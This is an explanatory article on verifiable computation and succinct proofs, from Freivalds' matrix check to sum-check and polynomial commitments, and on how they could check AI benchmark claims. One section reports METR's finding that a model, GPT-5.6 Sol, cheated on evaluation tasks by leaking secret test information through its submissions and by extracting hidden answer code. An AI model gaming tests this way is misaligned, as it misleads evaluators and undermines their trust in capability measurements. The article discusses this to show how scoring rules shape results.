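# Verifiable computation and succinct proofs as checks on machine work

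## What it means to check a computation without repeating it

Verifiable computation, a part of cryptography and theoretical computer science, studies how one party can confirm the result of another party's computation with far less work than the computation took. The party that did the computation answers questions about it or attaches a short proof to the result, and the other party runs a quick test. Theorists laid the foundations between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, but for a long time nobody could use them in practice. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, a book-length survey of the field, estimates that a naive implementation would take trillions of years of computing, even for a very short program. The methods have since become efficient enough that blockchain operators use them to prove they processed transactions correctly, and researchers now apply them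 to machine learning.

In verifiable computation, a party with a lot of computing power reports a result, and a party with much less, which has no particular reason to trust the first, must decide whether to believe it. Thaler's example is a business that stores its data with a cloud provider and asks the provider to run a program on them. The answer may be wrong because the provider lost some data, a machine failed, or the provider cheated. A reader of AI results is in the same position as the business. A developer publishes a benchmark score or states which data went into a training run, or a group of AI agents hands over a research paper full of computed numbers, and the reader usually lacks the hardware to repeat the work.

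Repeating the computation would defeat the purpose of handing it to someone else. One alternative is to give the same task to several parties and take the majority answer. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) mentions this as the suggested practice on BOINC, a Berkeley platform through which volunteers lend their computers to scientific projects. It works only if most of the volunteers answer correctly. The methods below work even with a single party that may be lying.

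### Prover, verifier, completeness and soundness

In cryptography, the prover is the party that did the computation, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. In an interactive proof, the verifier sends the prover a series of challenges, some of which depend on random choices, then accepts or rejects the claim. The protocol must be complete, meaning that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. It must also be sound, meaning that the verifier accepts a false claim only with a stated, very small probability, whatever the prover does.

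That probability comes entirely from the verifier's own random choices, not from any estimate of the prover's honesty or competence. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985), where they pointed out that the verifier need not know anything about the prover as long as it can trust its own coin tosses.

Soundness also differs from the accuracy figures that AI developers usually report. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, separates average-case from worst-case trust. A model that scores 90% on a mathematics benchmark is right about nine times in ten on similar questions, but the score gives a user little information about any particular answer. A soundness bound applies to each false claim separately, including one that an adversary chose carefully.

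### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

The simplest worked case dates from 1977, and University of Washington's *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis*, a set of course notes, counts it among the first published uses of randomness in algorithms. Rūsiņš Freivalds asked how to check a matrix product without multiplying the matrices. (Matrix products also make up most of the arithmetic inside a neural network.)

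Suppose the verifier has two n × n matrices, A and B, and the prover returns a matrix C and claims that C = AB. The schoolbook method uses n multiplications for each of the product's n² entries, so it takes n³ in total, or a billion when n is 1,000. Asymptotically faster methods exist, but Thaler notes that the fastest known one is not practical.

Freivalds' verifier instead draws a random vector r with n entries, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. It computes Br, then A(Br), and separately computes Cr, accepting if A(Br) equals Cr. The verifier doesn't need to compute AB, because A(Br) equals (AB)r for any r. Raskhodnikova (2022), in *Randomness in Computing*, counts three matrix-vector products. Each takes n² multiplications, so for n = 1,000 the total is about three million instead of a billion.

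If C is correct, the two vectors agree for every r, so the check never rejects a true claim. If C is wrong, the vectors differ for at least half of all possible r. UC Riverside's *FreivaldsTrick* gives a short argument for this. Let D = AB − C. Since C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row i and column j. Each 0/1 vector has a partner that differs from it only in position j. Switching between the two changes the i-th entry of Dr by that nonzero amount, so the entry can be zero for at most one of them. For at least one vector in each pair, then, A(Br) and Cr differ.

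Suppose a prover multiplies the matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover returns 23 in place of 22.

| Random vector r | A(Br) | Cr | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accepts |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accepts |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (23, 50) | rejects |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (42, 93) | rejects |

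A single check can miss a wrong C up to half the time, but the verifier can repeat it with a new random vector each time. The probability that a wrong C passes k checks is at most 1/2^k. For twenty checks, that is at most 1 in 1,048,576, and they take about 60 million multiplications, or 6% of the number in the direct computation.

If one of C's million entries is wrong, a verifier that recomputes entries at random has to recompute half a million of them to have an even chance of finding it, which takes 500 million multiplications. Freivalds' check reaches the same odds with three million, because each entry of Cr combines a whole row of C, so an error anywhere in the row has a good chance of changing the result. Most later proof systems use the same effect on a larger scale. They encode the data so that a small error anywhere changes the encoding almost everywhere, then check a few random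 positions.

Thaler's version of the check is much more likely to catch an error in a single round. The verifier works modulo a prime p, picks a random number r, and uses the vector (1, r, r², …, rⁿ⁻¹). A wrong C passes for at most n − 1 of the p possible values of r. With n = 1,000 and p near 2⁶¹, the chance of missing an error in one round is less than 1 in 10¹⁵.

Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024) report in *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* that, despite substantial work, no one has found an equally fast check that handles arbitrary matrices without random choices. The verifier must also have C before it draws r. In the 2 by 2 example, a prover who knew in advance that the verifier would draw (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of C undetected. If the chance of accepting a wrong answer is one in a million, a prover who can keep submitting new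 wrong answers will eventually succeed, so designers of proof systems aim for a far smaller chance.

### Commitments and zero knowledge

Sending the whole answer is the simplest way to fix it before the challenges come. When the data are too large to send, or the prover wants to keep them private, the prover can instead send a commitment, a short string that fixes the data without revealing them. Gozon and Tian write that a commitment must be hiding, so that the receiver cannot work out the contents from the string, and binding, so that the sender cannot later open it to two different contents. A developer who committed to a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, could not swap in a better model halfway through an evaluation.

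Commitments also let a prover convince someone while keeping the evidence secret. Gozon and Tian work through a standard case. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines, and the prover claims to know a way to colour the points with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round the prover shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of every point. The verifier picks one line at random, the prover opens the commitments at its two ends, and the verifier rejects if the colours match. If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must have matching ends, so in a graph with 100 lines the verifier has at least a 1 in 100 chance of picking such a line each round. After 10,000 rounds the chance that a false claim goes undetected is below 10⁻⁴³. An honest prover reveals only two different colours in random order in each round.

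This property, that the verifier learns only that the claim is true, is called zero knowledge. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff defined it exactly in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989), the journal version of their 1985 paper. The verifier must be able to generate, without the prover and in a feasible amount of time, everything it sees during the protocol, with the same or almost the same probabilities. This must hold even for a verifier that breaks the rules to learn more. The colouring protocol meets this condition because anyone can make up a pair of different random colours.

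Any statement with a short proof that a computer can check quickly can be translated into a question about colouring some graph. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson used this fact in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* to show that all such statements have zero-knowledge proofs, assuming secure encryption exists. A zero-knowledge proof is not the same as a short one, but Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) observe in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that people in the blockchain industry often apply the label "ZK" to proofs that are merely short.

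### Proofs and arguments

In a proof, in the strict sense, the soundness bound holds against any prover, even one with unlimited computing power. Freivalds' check is a proof, provided the prover cannot predict the vectors, because more computing power does not change the share of vectors that expose a wrong C. In an argument, the bound holds only against provers that run in polynomial time, meaning their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size. Convincing "proofs" of false claims may then exist, but a prover would have to break some piece of cryptography to find one.

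Short commitments make it hard to avoid assuming that the prover has limited computing power. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of, for example, 256 bits. There are more files than strings, so some files share a string, and an all-powerful prover could find two such files and swap them. The commitment binds in practice because nobody knows a feasible way to find such a pair. Relying on this is a small concession for someone weighing an AI company's claim, because a brute-force search would take about 2¹²⁸ evaluations of the hash function, far beyond any company's hardware. The remaining risk is an undiscovered weakness in the function itself.

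### From 1985 to 2008

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff compared a traditional proof to one "written down in a book", whose author has to answer every possible question in advance, and their own kind to one "explained in class", where the listeners can interrupt. Interaction, combined with the verifier's secret coin tosses, made it possible to prove statements for which nobody knows a short written proof. One example is the claim that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same apart from their labels, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

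In papers published in 1992, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, showed that interactive proofs with an efficient verifier exist for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an exponential amount of time. The proof of this result, written IP = PSPACE, introduced the sum-check protocol, on which many modern systems still rely. But Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum note that the honest prover in these protocols needs more than polynomial time even when the original problem is easy, so nobody could have used the protocols to check ordinary computations.

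The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, from the same years, concerned written proofs. Thaler describes the verifier as a lazy journal referee. An author can rewrite any traditional proof in a slightly redundant format so that a referee who reads only a few randomly chosen symbols will almost certainly notice if the proof is wrong. Two problems kept this from being practical. The prover had to send the whole long proof even though the verifier would read almost none of it, and the guarantee failed if the prover could change the proof after learning which symbols the verifier wanted to see.

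Kilian removed both obstacles with a commitment. His prover writes out the long proof, hashes it down to a short string, sends only that string, and then opens the few positions the verifier asks for. The verifier's time grows roughly with the length of the input, and the messages are tiny compared with the computation. Micali then removed the interaction. His prover computes the verifier's challenges with a hash function, a step called the Fiat-Shamir transform, and produces a certificate in a single message. Thaler points out that the transcript of an interactive proof convinces only the verifier who took part, because an outsider cannot tell whether the prover knew the challenges in advance. Any reader can check a certificate like Micali's, which makes it suitable for publication. Both schemes are only arguments, however, and Micali's analysis also treats the hash function as if it were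 perfectly random.

In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum returned to strict proofs, which are sound against any prover without cryptographic assumptions, and looked for a prover that an ordinary computer could run. Their protocol applies to computations laid out as a circuit of simple logical steps in layers, where the steps within one layer can run at the same time. The circuit must follow a regular pattern so that the verifier need not read all of it. The prover's work is polynomial in the size of the circuit, while the verifier's work grows with the length of the input plus the number of layers, up to logarithmic factors. For a computation of a trillion steps in a thousand layers, the number of steps affects the verifier's work only logarithmically. A single run accepts a false claim up to half the time, as with Freivalds' check, and repetition lowers that. The main limitation is depth,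 because the verifier saves little or no work on a long chain of steps that each need the result of the one before.

### What the verifier still has to trust

Freivalds' check and the 2008 protocol rely on mathematics and the verifier's random numbers. Arguments also rely on a cryptographic assumption, usually that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Single-message arguments add another assumption, about the hash function that produces the challenges. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum were wary of this last assumption because earlier work had cast serious doubt on whether any concrete function could fully satisfy it, but engineers have relied on it widely.

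The verifier is also a program, and a mistake in it can make it accept a false claim even though the underlying theorem is true. Gozon and Tian stress that people write this code by hand and must also prove its completeness and soundness by hand.

The largest gap is usually in the statement being proved. Freivalds' check establishes that C is the product of A and B, but not that A and B were the intended matrices. Allen and colleagues describe the same gap in automated decisions generally. A person has an intention, someone turns it into a program, and the program turns an input into an output. A proof of correct execution covers only the last step. If the program doesn't match the intention, or the input is false, the proof still verifies.

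Every protocol described here also assumes that the computation has an exact mathematical description. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give this as the main reason the classical results do not carry over directly to supervising AI systems, where the correctness of a long legal contract, for instance, depends on human judgement that nobody can write as a program.

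## Turning a reported result into an exact statement

A claim about a computation must be written as a program, which cryptographers call a relation, before anyone can prove it. The relation reads the public inputs, which the verifier can see and which include the claimed result, and the witness, which is private data held by the prover. It then accepts or rejects. The claim is true if some witness makes the relation accept. In the graph-colouring protocol, the graph is the public input, the colouring is the witness, and the relation checks the colours.

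A claim about a graph takes little work to write as a program. But most claims about AI systems are sentences in a blog post or entries in a results table, such as "model M scores 71% on benchmark B", and someone has to make many choices before a computer can check them. Different choices can give different numbers, and a proof covers only the version the prover wrote down.

### The relation for a benchmark score

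South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, consider a developer that keeps its model's weights secret but wants to publish a score that outsiders can check. A zkSNARK is a short, single-message proof that keeps the witness secret, and here the witness is the weights W. The developer publishes the test questions, the correct answers and H(W), a hash of the weights that serves as a commitment. A proof for each question shows that weights with this hash produced the stated output, and a final proof covers all the individual proofs and the average.

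Suppose benchmark B has 500 questions and model M, a language model, answers 355 of them correctly. The relation then has to carry out these steps:

1. Hash the weights in the witness and reject if the result differs from the public hash.
2. Put each question into the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds it, and use the tokenizer to turn the prompt into the numbered word fragments that the model reads.
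3. Run the model and pick each fragment of the answer according to the sampling settings, with random numbers that come from a stated seed.
4. Run the grading program on each answer.
5. Drop any questions that the exclusion rule removes, apply the averaging rule, and accept only if the result equals the claimed score.

The figure "71%" is also inexact, since any count from 353 to 357 out of 500 rounds to it, so the statement should give the count or a range. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a proof system for language models, uses a range. The auditor fixes the scoring function and an acceptance band, the trainer commits to the weights, and the relation requires that those weights give the value v on sequences the auditor chose after the commitment. The auditor accepts only if v lies inside the band.

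Every input to the relation is either public or part of the witness, and the prover can choose any witness that satisfies the relation. If the prompt template were in the witness, a prover could use a template that contained the answer key and produce a valid proof of a 100% score. So anything that affects the score has to be public, or the prover has to commit to it in a way that lets the verifier rule out this kind of trick.

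If the developer publishes all the model's answers with their proofs, readers can compute whatever measure they like. South and colleagues point out that an auditor could then find, for instance, that a facial recognition system with good overall accuracy does much better on white and male faces. If the developer keeps the answers secret and proves only the final score, readers can't do this, and they also have to audit the code that calculates the score.

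### How each omission changes the number

Some items in the relation determine what the model answers. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a score as a function of the model, its settings, the harness (the code that feeds questions to the model and gives it tools), and the scoring. Its author bets that small changes to each of these would reorder the top five on most benchmarks. The post offers no measurements to support that bet, but each input could plausibly change a score.

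Without a hash of the weights, the proof shows only that some set of weights reaches the score. The developer could have tested a larger model than the one it sells, and South and colleagues note that the cost of running a strong model gives it a reason to do so. They also round the model's numbers so that the proof system can handle them. The statement should therefore specify whether the score belongs to the rounded model or the original.

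**Tokenizer and template.** If one tokenizer keeps "1234" as one token and another splits it in two, the model receives different input and may answer differently. Adding worked examples to the template, or an instruction to reason before answering, can also change the score.

**Sampling settings and seed.** Language models usually pick each fragment at random from a set of likely ones, and the settings control how random the choice is, how long the answer may run and how much the model may reason first. A prover who can choose the seed can run the benchmark many times and report the best result. If each answer independently had a 67% chance of being right, a 500-question score would vary between seeds with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, and the best of twenty seeds would average about 71%. Real scores vary less, because a model gets many questions right or wrong every time, but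 reporting the best result still biases the score in the prover's favour.

**Number of attempts.** A model that solves each question half the time, independently on each attempt, scores 87.5% if one success in three attempts is enough and 12.5% if all three must succeed.

The remaining items turn a fixed set of answers into a number. Suppose that 400 of B's questions are algebra, of which M gets 300 right, and 100 are geometry, of which it gets 55 right. Twelve of the wrong answers are time-outs. Twenty of the right ones are in an unusual format, such as "0.5" where the key has "1/2". The same 500 saved answers then support all of these scores:

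| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every question, accept equivalent formats | 355 / 500 | 71.0% |
| Require an exact match with the key | 335 / 500 | 67.0% |
| Exclude the time-outs | 355 / 488 | 72.7% |
| Average the two subject scores | (75% + 55%) / 2 | 65.0% |
| Use the algebra questions only | 300 / 400 | 75.0% |

When another language model does the grading, its weights, prompt and settings belong in the relation too.

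The question list is easy to overlook because a benchmark's name seems to identify it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" to its source and finds that the score comes from MATH-500, one test within the MATH family. A single model can also appear under different names, such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4", so a reader can't always tell whether two names refer to the same system.

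Reuel and colleagues collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked for a few basic settings, including the prompt template, the reasoning setting and the maximum answer length. At least one was missing from 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same thing, outside parties had filled in 16.6% of these fields and developers none. The figures come from a shared database, which may lack settings that some developers published. When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Unstated settings probably explain some of these differences, though different seeds would cause some disagreement even between careful evaluators.

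Missing details can also make a result impossible to recover. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) compares the benchmark's intended protocol with the files that remained. The audit withdraws a ranking of five models because nobody had preserved the exact model identities, a valid set of common inputs or a clinical reference standard. It also withdraws a comparison between two versions of a system built on Claude, Anthropic's model, because the code had run the same prompt under both labels. A proof of each run would have revealed this mistake only if the relation had included the prompt as a public input and someone had read it.

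### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published three very different scores from its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and explained how it got each one. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have the model attempt the same tasks. They then fit a curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance falls to 50%.

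GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and METR detected it doing so at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depends on what METR does with these runs:

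| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The largest figure is about 24 times the smallest. METR could, in principle, commit to the records of every run and attach a succinct proof to any of the three figures. The three relations would differ only in the few lines that handle cheating, and all three proofs would be valid. A reader who saw only "270 hours, with proof" would know that the arithmetic was correct but would still have a misleading idea of the model.

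None of the rules is clearly right. A run that METR marks as a failure might have succeeded if the model had tried to solve the task honestly, so the standard rule may understate what the model can do. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR found that discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval stretches to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art partly from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend. A proof of the horizon calculation could not support that judgement.

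The standard rule has one advantage for a reader because METR adopted it before testing this model. An evaluator who chooses the rule after seeing the three numbers can choose which one to report.

The relation would also need labels showing which runs involved cheating. METR's definition refers to the "expected evaluation constraints" of each task, and deciding whether a run broke them can take judgement. The simplest solution is to make the labels a public input, so the proof shows that the horizon is 11.3 hours given these labels. Readers would still have to trust METR for the labels and for the prompt, which matters because METR believes that the wording of the instructions influences how often a model cheats.

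The human times are another input. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded at a task and leaves out those who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a recalculation by the forum user ErnestScribbler (2026), found that taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28–47%. The same shift would raise the standard figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 11.3 hours to between 14 and 17. The doubling time, which is how long it takes for new models' horizons to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is one person's analysis, with code written almost entirely by AI, but the pattern makes sense because a choice that raises every model's horizon by a similar factor hardly affects the rate of growth. A loosely stated rule therefore matters less for a claim about the trend than for a claim about one model.

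### How many published claims are exact enough

Anyone can compare the three results because METR stated its rules. In *From Claim to Check*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Chaudhury tested how often AI developers do the same. The audit covers 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers. Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could check each claim using only the information released with it, and scored the claim's reproducibility on a six-field rubric. Only 21%, about 13 claims, were directly verifiable.

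The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test protocol, and lack of access to things an outsider would need, such as the context of the evaluation. Cryptographic proofs could help mostly with the lack of access. A developer that won't release its weights or test questions can put them in the witness and still prove the score, although readers have to trust that the secret questions are good. Proofs help less with the other two causes, because ambiguous wording leaves no single relation to prove and an incomplete protocol lets the prover fill the gaps.

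Chaudhury describes the audit as a proof of concept, and a sample of 61 claims scored on a custom rubric can't give a precise rate for the whole industry. Mahule's larger audit, *From Claims to Compliance*, used a three-point scale to rate 412 claims from 68 model cards (the information sheets that accompany published models) and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same tests. It found that 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated. The two audits measured different things, so the gap between 21% and 38% means little, but most claims in each sample fell short of the standard applied to them.

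### Is the claim ready to prove?

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking exactly what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A relation specifies what they tested, but it doesn't connect the test to the claim, since a proof that M answered 355 of 500 questions correctly isn't evidence that M can do a mathematician's job. *Frontier Lag* (2026) includes VERSIO-AI, a more technical checklist of what academic authors should disclose so that readers can reconstruct the tested model's configuration. A proof needs the same details, given as exact files and values.

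Before asking for a proof of a reported result, a reader can check the following:

- Could a stranger write the whole scoring program from the published description, without asking the developer anything?
- Does the statement identify the exact weights, tokenizer, prompt template, harness, sampling settings and question list, by a hash or a public file?
- Who chose the random seed, and could they have tried several?
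- What happens to runs that crash, time out, refuse or cheat, and did the evaluator set that rule before seeing the scores?
- Which inputs come from human judgement or another model's judgement, and who vouches for them?
- What is in the witness, and would the claim still mean anything if the prover had chosen the most convenient value for each item?
- Does the conclusion the reader cares about follow from the number?

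## How a succinct proof is built

A relation can be as long as the computation it describes, so a verifier who ran it would repeat the work. A SNARK (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) avoids this by proving in one short message that the prover knows a witness the relation would accept. *When Proofs Meet Hardware* (2026) describes the design most SNARKs share. An interactive protocol turns the computation into claims about polynomials, a commitment scheme stops the prover from changing those polynomials, and the Fiat-Shamir transform removes the interaction.

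### Writing the program as a circuit

An arithmetic circuit is a list of small steps, called gates, that add or multiply numbers. The numbers come from a finite field, usually the integers modulo a prime p, where results wrap round after p − 1. With p = 101, for example, 60 + 60 = 19, and 51 acts as one half because 2 × 51 = 102, which equals 1. Field arithmetic is exact, so the prover and verifier can't disagree about rounding. But the circuit's designer has to make sure that wrap-around never makes a wrong answer look right.

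Consider the program "if s is 1, return x × y, otherwise return x + y". A circuit cannot skip a branch, so it computes both and selects one. For x = 3, y = 4 and s = 1, the prover fills in this table:

| Gate | Left (L) | Right (R) | Output (O) | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. x × y | 3 | 4 | 12 | L × R = O |
| 2. x + y | 3 | 4 | 7 | L + R = O |
| 3. s × (gate 1) | 1 | 12 | 12 | L × R = O |
| 4. (1 − s) × (gate 2) | 7 | 1 | 0 | L − L × R = O |
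| 5. gate 3 + gate 4 | 12 | 0 | 12 | L + R = O |
| 6. s is 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | unused | L × R − L = 0 |

The sixth gate is easy to forget, but without it a prover could set s to 2, which selects neither branch, and the circuit would return 2 × 12 − 7 = 17.

A single equation covers every rule in the table: q₁L + q₂R + q₃LR − q₄O + q₅ = 0. The five q values are public and differ from row to row. For an addition gate, q₁, q₂ and q₄ are 1 and the others are 0. The equation comes from a proof system called Plonk. *zkPHIRE* (2025), which presents a hardware accelerator for such proofs, describes the equation as having five terms and eight columns of data. The circuit also needs a wiring check to ensure that gate 3 reads the same 12 that gate 1 outputs.

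### Turning the circuit into one sum

The prover must show that the equation holds in every row, and a real circuit may have a billion rows. The prover pads the table until the number of rows is a power of two, gives each row a binary label, and treats each column as a polynomial. Suppose a column has the entries 3, 5, 4 and 9 in rows 00, 01, 10 and 11. The only polynomial of degree at most one in each variable that takes these values is f(x, y) = 3 + x + 2y + 3xy, which cryptographers call the multilinear extension of the column.

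The polynomial also has values at points that are not rows, such as f(2, 3) = 29. If the prover changes the 9 to a 10, the polynomial becomes 3 + x + 2y + 4xy, which equals 35 at the same point. The new polynomial differs from the original wherever x and y are both nonzero. Comparing two columns at one random point therefore detects a difference almost as reliably as comparing them entry by entry.

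Let G be the left-hand side of the gate equation in a given row, which should be 0. The verifier gives each row a random weight, so that when G is added up over all the rows, an error of +1 in one row is unlikely to cancel an error of −1 in another. The weights require only one random number per bit of the row label, r₁ to rₙ. A row's weight is a product with one factor for each bit, rᵢ if the bit is 1 and 1 − rᵢ if it is 0. If G is nonzero in any row, the weighted sum is 0 with probability at most n/p. The prover now has to prove only that this very long sum equals 0.

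### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which dates from the work on IP = PSPACE, lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. For example, suppose a prover claims that the values of the polynomial g(a, b, c) = 2a³ + ac + bc add up to 12 when a, b and c each run over 0 and 1. The eight values are 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 2 and 4, so the claim is true.

In the first round, the prover leaves a as a variable, adds up g over the four settings of b and c, and sends the result, 8a³ + 2a + 1. The verifier puts in a = 0 and a = 1 and gets 1 and 11, which add up to the claimed 12. It must still check that the prover sent the right polynomial, so it picks a random value for a, here 2, and asks for a proof that the sum of g(2, b, c) over b and c equals 8 × 8 + 4 + 1 = 69. This is the same kind of claim as before, with one variable fewer.

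| Round | Prover's message | Verifier's check | Random challenge | Next value to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8a³ + 2a + 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | a = 2 | 69 |
| 2 | 34 + b | 34 + 35 = 69 | b = 3 | 37 |
| 3 | 16 + 5c | 16 + 21 = 37 | c = 6 | 46 |

After the third round no variables remain, so the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 itself, finds that it matches, and accepts.

The verifier evaluated g once instead of eight times. This reduces its work only a little here, but the reduction grows quickly with the number of variables. With 30 variables the sum has over a billion terms, while the protocol has 30 rounds. In each round the prover sends one more number than the degree of the polynomial, according to *zkPHIRE*. The weighted gate equation has degree four in each variable, so the prover sends 150 numbers for a billion-gate circuit. Computing them takes far more work, because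 the prover has to go through the whole table. But the table halves in size each round, so the prover's total work is only a small multiple of its work in the first round.

### Catching a false sum

Suppose the prover claims that the sum is 13. The correct first message, 8a³ + 2a + 1, would fail the verifier's first check because its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 11, which don't add up to 13. To pass, the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as 8a³ + 3a + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 12. But with the challenge a = 2, the prover's polynomial gives 71 while the true sum of g(2, b, c) is 69, so the prover must now defend another false claim.

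The cheating prover can continue with 34 + 3b, since its values at b = 0 and b = 1 are 34 and 37, which sum to 71. The challenge b = 3 gives 43, where the true value is 37. The prover can then send 16 + 11c, whose values at c = 0 and c = 1 are 16 and 27, which sum to 43. The challenge c = 6 gives 82, but the verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 46 and rejects because the two values differ.

A cheating prover can succeed only if some challenge is a point where its false polynomial agrees with the true one. The two first-round polynomials above agree only at a = 0. If the verifier had picked 0, the next claim would have been true and the prover could have answered honestly from then on. Two different polynomials of degree d agree on at most d points, so the chance of this happening in any one round is at most d/p. Over all rounds, the soundness error is at most the number of variables times the degree,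 divided by the size of the field. In the example, this bound is 3 × 3 / p, which is about 9% for p = 101, too high to be useful, but less than 1 in 10¹⁷ for p near 2⁶¹. The verifier must also reject any message whose degree is too high, because a polynomial of high enough degree could agree with the true one almost everywhere.

### Polynomial commitments

In the example, the verifier knew g and could evaluate it. In a real proof, the columns L, R and O belong to the witness, so the verifier cannot compute their values at the final random point, and it cannot accept the prover's reported values without checking them.

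*zkComposer* (2026) divides a polynomial commitment scheme into four algorithms. Setup produces the public parameters, Commit turns a polynomial into a short string, Open gives the polynomial's value at a requested point along with a proof, and Verify checks that proof. The scheme is binding if every value the prover opens comes from one fixed polynomial of limited degree, and hiding if the commitment reveals nothing beyond the opened values. The prover commits to its columns before the verifier picks any challenges, and opens them at a single point after the last round.

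One family of commitment schemes needs only a hash function. *Sable* (2026) describes a proof system for language models that uses a scheme of this kind. The entries of the earlier column 3, 5, 4, 9 become the coefficients of m(X) = 3 + 5X + 4X² + 9X³. The prover evaluates m at eight points, twice its number of coefficients, a step called Reed-Solomon encoding. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the results in groups and hashing those hashes together until one hash remains. That hash is the commitment. To reveal one of the results later, the prover sends it with the few hashes that link it to the commitment.

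The prover then folds the column in half repeatedly. It splits the entries into those in even positions (3, 4) and those in odd positions (5, 9), and combines them as (1 − r) × even + r × odd for a challenge r. With r = 3 the result is (9, 19). A second fold with r = 2 gives −9 + 38 = 29, which is f(2, 3). Folding down to one entry gives the value of the column's polynomial at the point formed by the challenges. In a real proof, the challenges must be new random numbers that the prover could not have known when it committed. *Sable* uses the BaseFold method, which runs a sum-check alongside the folds to connect the random point with the one the verifier asked about.

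After each fold, the prover encodes and commits to the shorter column, and the verifier spot-checks that each layer follows from the one before. Each check combines two entries from one layer and compares the result with an entry in the next. For example, suppose m(2) = 101 and m(−2) = −63. Half their sum is 19, the even part, and their difference divided by 4 is 41, the odd part. Folding with r = 3 gives 19 + 3 × (41 − 19) = 85, and the next layer, 9 + 19X, also equals 85 at X = 2² = 4. A prover that committed to something far from a valid encoding would fail many such checks, so a modest number of random checks is enough to catch it.

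These spot checks make up most of the proof's length. If the first layer has a million entries, each spot check needs about 20 hashes of 32 bytes for that layer, 19 for the next and so on, or nearly 7 kilobytes in all. A hundred spot checks would take almost 700 kilobytes, though real systems use various methods to send less.

### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

The Fiat-Shamir transform removes the need for a live verifier. In the sum-check example, the prover would hash the relation, the public inputs, the commitments and its first message, 8a³ + 2a + 1, and use the result as the challenge for a. It would then hash all of this together with its second message to get the challenge for b.

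The blog Cryptography Engineering explains why this stops the prover from choosing a convenient challenge. If the prover alters its message after seeing the challenge, the hash also changes, which gives it a new challenge. The prover can still try many messages in the hope of a lucky hash, which cryptographers call grinding. If each try has at most a 9 in 2⁶¹ chance of success, 2⁵⁰ tries could succeed with a probability of up to 0.4%. If the challenges come from a field with about 2¹²⁸ elements, that probability falls below 1 in 10²². An error rate that would be fine in a live exchange with a verifier can therefore be too high for a published proof.

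The security proof for the transform still treats the hash function as perfectly random, which real hash functions are not. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) exploited this difference to attack a widely studied protocol.

The full procedure for the prover is now:

1. Run the program and fill in the table of gate values.
2. Commit to the private columns.
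3. Hash the statement and the commitments to get the random row weights.
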